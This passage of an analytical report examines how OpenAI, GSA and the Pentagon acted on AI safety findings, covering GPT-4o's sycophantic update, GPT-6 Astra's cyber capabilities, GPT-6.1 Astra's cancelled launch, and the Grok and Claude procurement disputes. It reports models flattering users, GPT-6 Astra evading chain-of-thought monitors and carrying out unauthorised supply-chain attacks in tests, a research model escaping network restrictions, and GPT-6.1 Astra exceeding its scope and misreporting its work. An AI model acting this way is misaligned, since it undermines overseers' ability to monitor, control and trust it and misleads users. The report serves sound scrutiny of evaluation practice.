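However, the plan depended on someone recognising a bad result within days. A working cyberattack written by the model would have been easy to spot, but if the model had given biologists slightly more help than expected, the evaluators would have needed follow-up tests to find out whether this mattered. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

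The published ratings cannot show that a week was enough either, because rushed tests tend to produce low scores, which make the rush look harmless.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offered two explanations for the rushed testing. OpenAI's leaders might have been reckless for the sake of commercial success, or they might have thought that people exaggerated the dangers of current AI. The second would be a poor reason to shorten the tests, because they were supposed to check whether the model was as harmless as everyone expected. OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's voice function to the autumn while safety tests continued.

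### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

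The flattery came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

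OpenAI used four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on prepared questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | They did not block the launch |
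| User trial (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not added this work to its launch process. The expert testers did not explicitly name flattery as the problem.

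OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This was a mild permissive override. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' warning, but it does not report that any tester advised against the launch. The post-mortem uses "we" throughout and does not identify who made the decision, which could have been Altman, a product manager or a committee that included some of the testers.

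OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended an episode that had lasted about five days.

The launch is partly defensible because OpenAI quickly reversed it. A company needs less evidence for a decision it can reverse in a day than for one it cannot reverse, such as releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. It later acknowledged that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

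### Why the user trial outweighed the testers

OpenAI informally calls its expert testing "vibe checks". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and the user trial override these checks. Those results may have been accurate, but they didn't measure the issue the testers had raised.

Suppose users compared the old and new versions 10,000 times and preferred the new one in 55 per cent of cases. The margin of error would be about one percentage point, so OpenAI could be confident that users preferred the update. But because people often like flattery, a more flattering model could get the same score as a more helpful one. A million comparisons would shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, but OpenAI still couldn't tell from the score which of the two it had built.

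OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures it used to judge user trials. The trial was therefore likely to favor a model that had learned to win approval. The offline tests, which seemed to provide independent support, could not rule out flattery either, because none of them measured it.

The expert testers could notice a problem that nobody had put on a list, but for the same reason they had no score to report. If a tester says a model feels off, a manager doesn't know how bad the problem is, how many people it will affect or how long it will take to fix. But the manager knows what a delay would cost, and can point to the trial to justify the launch later.

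The people who approved the launch deserve some sympathy, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that halted a launch each time would release very little. To judge how seriously to take this warning, OpenAI needed to know how often testers' earlier warnings had proved right. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, enough to start keeping count, but it mentions no such record in its post-mortem.

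OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days while the uneasy testers worked out what bothered them. If they had decided that it praised bad ideas, someone could have written a hundred bad ideas, shown them to both versions and counted how often each version praised them, which would have given OpenAI numbers on the testers' concern too.

### The rules OpenAI promised to change

The most important change was to OpenAI's grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI had previously used its tests for hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and deception more to track progress than to block releases. In the post-mortem, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers'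 unease could have been enough to stop the April update.

The company also said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, improve its offline tests and user trials, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Volunteers would try some models before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

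These promises give testers' judgement a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who may decide that an objection is too weak to stop a launch. A flattery test should catch another model with the same fault. If the next fault is one that no test covers, a few testers may again have only a feeling to set against a successful trial, and whoever approves the launch can still overrule them.

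## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a limited release and a cancelled one

In August and September 2026, OpenAI changed its plans for two flagship models because of safety tests. It delayed GPT-6 Astra and withheld the model's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary users. It then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes went beyond its instructions and misreported what it had done. OpenAI's leaders largely acted on the findings both times, though they interpreted one of the company's rules leniently while preparing the first model for release.

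### From warning to release in four weeks

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

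OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met them continued. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

Some of that summer's pauses had a different cause, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

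On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in a post that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later.

### What the tests found

In one benchmark, Astra had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. It scored 100 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

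OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the commercial version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

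Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold for the Critical label refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described successes against two. Leaders who wanted to avoid the label could have called this evidence insufficient and asked for more tests. OpenAI applied the label anyway, which is the best evidence in the Astra case that the findings influenced its decisions. However, the label was easier to accept because OpenAI had already decided that it could release a Critical model.

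### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has separate rules for releasing a Critical model and for developing one. A release needs sufficient safeguards, as for a High model. Under the stricter development rule, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard".

The framework gives pages of example safeguards that might meet the High standard, but none for the Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models became Critical, but when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to the 2025 version. Later that month the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

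OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it. OpenAI drew up stricter controls as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical, and it stopped the work that did not meet them. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, so the duty to halt arguably did not apply until 1 September, when the new controls were in place. The release rule is more flexible still, because the framework lists limiting access to trusted users as a legitimate safeguard. On this reading, the framework was meant to allow restricted releases.

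A critic could reply that "halt further development" means stopping all development. OpenAI let some Astra work continue while it was introducing the new controls, and the framework calls for extreme caution even with models that are only forecast to become Critical. The company also wrote the standard knowing which model would have to meet it, then decided for itself that the model had passed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and other work on safety cases propose that developers set out such a justification in a form that others can challenge, but in this case outsiders cannot tell what result would have counted as a failure.

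That problem was visible before Astra. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even at the High level.

The release probably obeyed the rule, because the rule lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient. But by continuing development, OpenAI reinterpreted the required halt as a pause only for work that didn't meet the new requirements. This may have been sensible, since staff could hardly test Astra's safeguards without running Astra. However, OpenAI could have written that exception into the framework in 2025, before it had a valuable model to release.

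The advisory group's role is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that an internal report on the safeguards "informed" the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This wording suggests that the group and the leadership agreed, but the statement would also be true if the group had wanted tighter restrictions.

### The risk OpenAI accepted

OpenAI blocked most advanced cyber work for ordinary users. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test tasks that required it to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. It completed 92 per cent with the looser settings of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI initially limited this kind of access to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks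 unrelated to security, so the restrictions also made the product worse for some paying customers.

The safeguards were better than those on earlier models but far from perfect. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters had to catch the rest. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new tricks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

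The least reassuring finding was that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and stop the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorised. Astra controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI published these findings on the day of release. It argued that the evasion occurred mostly when testers had asked for it, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor.

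OpenAI's development controls failed again within weeks, with a different model. On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff missed that deadline by about two hours.

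OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

### A British test with the opposite result

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably acts as people intend. Its evidence included a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Staff gave models extremely hard security tasks and left a tempting target nearby, so a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

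UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, using simulated security exercises to count how often a model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.5, an older model, never did so in a smaller set of tests.

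| Test, with the usual safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the task | 56% | 0% |
| UK AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct. UK AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it were no more willing to attack. As UK AISI acknowledged, Astra may also have realised it was in a simulation, and it may have decided that nothing it did there could cause harm. But skill cannot explain why Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. In some runs it continued after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was off limits.

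OpenAI's test may have been too narrow. A model that has stopped misbehaving in one kind of situation can still misbehave in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Customers who read only the original card would have had a more favorable impression of the model.

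UK AISI's result became public in late September, more than three weeks after the release. If OpenAI's leaders had it beforehand, they released the model despite a serious warning about its behaviour. They could have answered that UK AISI had switched off the classifiers and other protections included in the customer version of Astra. That answer is fair, but it relies heavily on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade.

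### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

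Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions. OpenAI has not published figures for how often this happened, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of the bar.

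The new model had improved in another way, as it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and overstepping. A model that must finish a long task alone needs to persist through obstacles, but sometimes the obstacle is a rule or a missing permission, and the model should stop and ask. OpenAI could have accepted some overstepping in exchange for greater persistence, but it chose caution.

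GPT-6.1 Astra's future is unclear. Gangwar (2026) described a cancelled launch in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, whereas Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had shelved it. A shelved model could return after more training. OpenAI may also use a model internally without selling it, if it meets the safeguards for internal use.

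GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The company was giving more independence to a model that had overstepped its limits in UK AISI's tests. One day earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had dropped the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for overstepping. These decisions are consistent if OpenAI required a new model to behave at least as well as the last one, but that standard would let a new model repeat the last one's faults.

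### Why the findings counted

For GPT-6 Astra, the record most clearly supports the threshold as a constraint on OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before it tested Astra, and it invoked the definition the day after deciding that Astra might qualify. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, citing the same decision. Without a threshold, the leaders could have treated the scores as an impressive new feature and debated what to do about them. The threshold committed them to extra protection but let them decide how much.

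A published threshold cannot explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework sets thresholds for three capabilities, and neither overstepping instructions nor misleading users is among them. It mentions lying to users only as evidence that a safeguard has failed. Jain's "bar" may have been an internal limit that OpenAI set before the tests, or a judgement it made after seeing the results.

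Recent incidents clearly mattered too. OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold doesn't explain everything that slowed Astra down. The evidence linking the incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation is circumstantial but strong. The model's faults resembled the behaviour that had just embarrassed the company, and news of the cancellation came eight days after another model had escaped its network restrictions. After these incidents, a manager could no longer dismiss overstepping in a test as something that happens only in the lab.

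The evidence that outside scrutiny influenced these decisions is weaker. OpenAI promised in August to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and Axios reported that the incidents had increased scrutiny of the whole industry. UK AISI's findings came out around the time of the cancellation. But Jain attributed the cancellation to OpenAI's own tests, and there is no public evidence that pressure from a government or an outside evaluator changed either outcome.

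The news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would normally have been a good time to launch a model. OpenAI could still wait because it had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. Before the GPT-4o launch, a tested fallback version had similarly made a failed test less of a setback. Customers would also have disliked an agent that misreported its work, which gave OpenAI a business reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same leaders would do if a profitable model failed a test that customers did not care about and a rival was about to launch.

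OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. On 30 November it called for developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, partly so that cautious companies would not lose business to the others. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that the company cited its September pause as an example of putting safety first despite the competitive disadvantage. Earlier in November, OpenAI had returned to the market it had restricted in September, with a product called GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI advertises the product on its *Safety* page as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

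## Grok in the US government: bought despite evaluators' warnings

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let the military use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified systems. Specialists at several federal agencies had reportedly warned that the model was unsafe or insecure. Days later, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude, a rival model from Anthropic that had passed the government's security checks. The Grok purchase looks like a permissive override, though much of the evidence about the warnings comes from unnamed officials.

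### Early warnings and a $200 million contract

The National Security Agency (NSA) conducted a classified review of several large language models in November 2024. People familiar with the review said it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). They said the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

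During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue any use of Grok. Unnamed people told the newspaper that the data behind the model was hard to trace, its guardrails were weak, and xAI had not tried hard enough to find flaws by hacking its own technology. More recent government testing reportedly found Grok more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated data corrupts the data a model relies on. This is a serious fault for an intelligence agency, because an adversary could plant false data to mislead its analysts.

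In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the same office awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received awards of the same size. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) describes the awards as money for developing AI workflows for national security missions. It is not publicly known whether anyone repeated the NSA's review before xAI's award. xAI had released newer versions of Grok by then, which may have fixed some of the faults.

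### Back on the list, on White House instructions

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other federal agencies. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* (August 2025), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained how the agency tests models. Testers first run a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves by default. Then they add a system prompt, and finally a "negative" one. A safety team runs sets of evaluations on each family of models, and a safety board considers whether the results meet its standards.

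It helps to vary the instructions because a model that behaves well only under the right prompt can fail when someone edits that prompt. Grok had just produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts in July, after someone apparently added a line to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims.

Whitman said his staff still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 before taking them to the board. That month GSA approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as vendors and launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models. Grok was not on the platform. The agency said its evaluations were continuing and that a model's absence was not "a final determination", according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Two unnamed sources told Wired that GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI because of the antisemitic posts.

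Later in August Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing branch, emailed his staff: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is a list of products that agencies can buy on terms GSA has negotiated, and "WH" is the White House. Wired published the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* noted that both versions of Grok were on sale in GSA's online marketplace by the end of the following week.

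This email is the best evidence in the Grok case. A named official wrote it at the time, and he cited an instruction from the White House as the reason for listing Grok, without mentioning a test result. But it does not prove that anyone overrode a finding. Whitman's team may have finished its evaluation by then, and the tests he had described were for models on GSA's own platform and may not have been required for joining the schedule. If the tests were required and unfinished, the White House caused them to be bypassed. It overrode a finding only if the results were already in and unfavourable.

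The evidence of an override at GSA is stronger for early 2026, when the agency kept Grok on the schedule. By then, a GSA team had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The Journal quoted the report as saying that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to comply with harmful requests when it had no added protections. The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to insiders cited in Futurism's *Dark Horse*.

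Gruenbaum replied that GSA had evaluated xAI's models through "a comprehensive internal review process", had followed established procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. That may all be true, but an official can follow every procedure and still reject the evaluators' findings. In the statement the Journal printed, he did not dispute the report's conclusion or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

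GSA still did not offer Grok on USAi, largely because of safety concerns, according to the newspaper's sources. Officials were told to add xAI's logo to the site anyway. GSA was therefore selling other agencies a model that it would not let their employees try on its own platform. This may be justified, since buyers can add their own filters and no agency has to buy from the schedule. However, a small agency without a testing team may reasonably assume that GSA has checked whatever it sells.

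### Approval for classified systems

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether the model met government ethics standards. The memos went up the chain of command. Johnson left in mid-February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. In the part of his public farewell that the Journal quoted, he praised his team for coping with "impossible situations" but did not give this reason for leaving.

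A month earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced in a speech at SpaceX, another Musk company, that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. He also named testing and evaluation among the "barriers" he was "blowing up", and said he had set up a team that could waive any requirement not set by statute (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully.

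Johnson's team may therefore have been judging Grok by ethical standards that Hegseth had rejected. He was entitled to change those standards, and he did so openly. But the other warnings still matter under his new definition. A model that is unusually easy to poison with false data, or that has security problems its rivals lack, would fall short of the definition's terms "truthful" and "securely".

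The warnings came before the Pentagon agreed to classified use, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*. It is unclear whether the person who approved the agreement had read them. If so, this was a permissive override in the strict sense. Otherwise, someone in the chain of command failed to pass them on, which would be closer to suppression if deliberate. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok.

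Documents and on-the-record statements establish the White House instruction, GSA's testing method, the wording of the "unsafe compliance" finding and the officials' replies. The accounts of the NSA's conclusion, the content of Johnson's memos and his reasons for leaving come from unnamed sources, who may have wanted to stop the purchase and so had reason to emphasize the worst details. But sources described similar worries at three agencies, and neither Gruenbaum nor Parnell denied them in the statements the newspaper printed.

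### Senator Warren's questions and Grok's use since

On 15 March Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for a copy of the agreement with xAI. Warren (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and Johnson, and whether it had put Grok through the testing it normally requires for purchases. She wanted answers by 30 March. A dated test report showing that xAI had fixed the problems would have been a good defence of the decision.

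The Pentagon has since given more detail about how it uses Grok than how it tested it. In June its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, submitted a sworn statement in a lawsuit over pollution from the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. According to C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he wrote that Grok was part of the Maven Smart System, which supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports that he also listed military planning, report writing, supply forecasts, medical supply lines and analysis of enemy positions. The officials the Journal cited had earlier found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

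Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Some headlines attributed the strikes to Grok, but the figure covers all of Maven, which originally ran on Claude, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The government was trying to have the lawsuit dismissed, so it had a motive to present Grok as indispensable. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* quotes its lawyers calling Grok one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks.

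On 31 August the Pentagon launched Grok on GenAI.mil, which had 1.7 million users. Hegseth had promised this for January, and because of the delay, Grok was in a targeting system before most office staff could use it. The announcement mentions accreditation for sensitive but unclassified information, which covers the security of the cloud service but not whether the model follows harmful instructions.

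Warren had also worried that Grok might leak government information. In November a security firm found that Grok Build, a commercial coding tool, had exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including a hospital group and Musk's own company, according to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. The flaw was in how the tool created web links, and the government version of Grok runs in a separate environment, so the leak is only weak evidence about the government version.

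### Claude: cleared, then banned

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work. Apart from the argument over terms of use, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Like Grok's accreditation, such clearances are better evidence of a supplier's security than of a model's behaviour.

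The military's contract allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing did not support its use for either purpose. He argued that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also objected to mass surveillance on principle, saying existing law was not written to address it.

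Hegseth had a reasonable answer to the second argument. In a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its military may lawfully do. His answer does not address the first argument, though, because a weapon can be legal to use and still be unreliable.

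He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second would have the Pentagon rely on a company that the first would label a risk.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even non-military business. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. The Pentagon had identified no such risk before 2 March, and the four-page memo giving its reasons was written after two of the government's three actions. Seventeen former security officials wrote in a brief, quoted in MeriTalk's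 *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that the "designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact."

This override restricted what the earlier clearances had allowed. The government argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but dropped this technical argument in court. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

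### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and acted arbitrarily. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

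On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the law at issue in California requires a bad motive, but held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act does not. Under that Act, Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malice too.

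The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during combat, which is a real risk of depending on any AI model. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the California court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the refusals.

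At the May hearing, majority judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, respectively, worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit Grok equally well. Neither court had to decide which model was safer, so the appeals ruling supports Hegseth's power to exclude Claude but doesn't show that excluding it made the military more secure.

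On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless Anthropic wins, federal contractors that depend on Claude face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The case is separate from the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models, which government testers had cleared.

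The Pentagon itself was slow to stop using Claude. Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*, a Serbian news report, cites unnamed sources who said that it was still using the model in late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran, partly through Maven. The department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August and confirmed only in early October that it had stopped. It would be very strange to leave a suspected saboteur's product in a targeting system for seven months, and by August the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. The delay does not prove that officials thought Claude was safe, though, because software built deep into other systems takes time to replace.

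### Terms, price, politics or test results?

| | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reported views of government specialists | Security concerns specific to Grok; "unsafe compliance" | None of the NSA's concerns about Grok; positive feedback on performance |
| Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
| GSA price | $0.42 per agency | $1 |
| "All lawful uses" | xAI agreed | Anthropic refused two uses |
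| Latest known position at the Pentagon | In Maven and on GenAI.mil | Excluded, with a rehearing request pending |

Price explains almost nothing about why the government bought Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reports that GSA said xAI had offered the lowest price and longest term of any such agreement. Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI's Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use* gives the price as $0.42, but a saving of 58 cents would not sway a federal department. The White House had also ordered Grok's return to the schedule a month before GSA announced the deal. Anthropic had much more money at stake, and presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

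Decisions based on test results would have favoured Claude, and for a while officials apparently made them that way. The NSA's review discouraged some Pentagon offices from using Grok, GSA kept it off USAi, and until early 2026 the military relied more on Claude, which many in the industry considered more reliable. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not believe the two were "peers in performance". The evaluations seem to have influenced officials choosing tools for their own work, but not the leaders who later chose for them.

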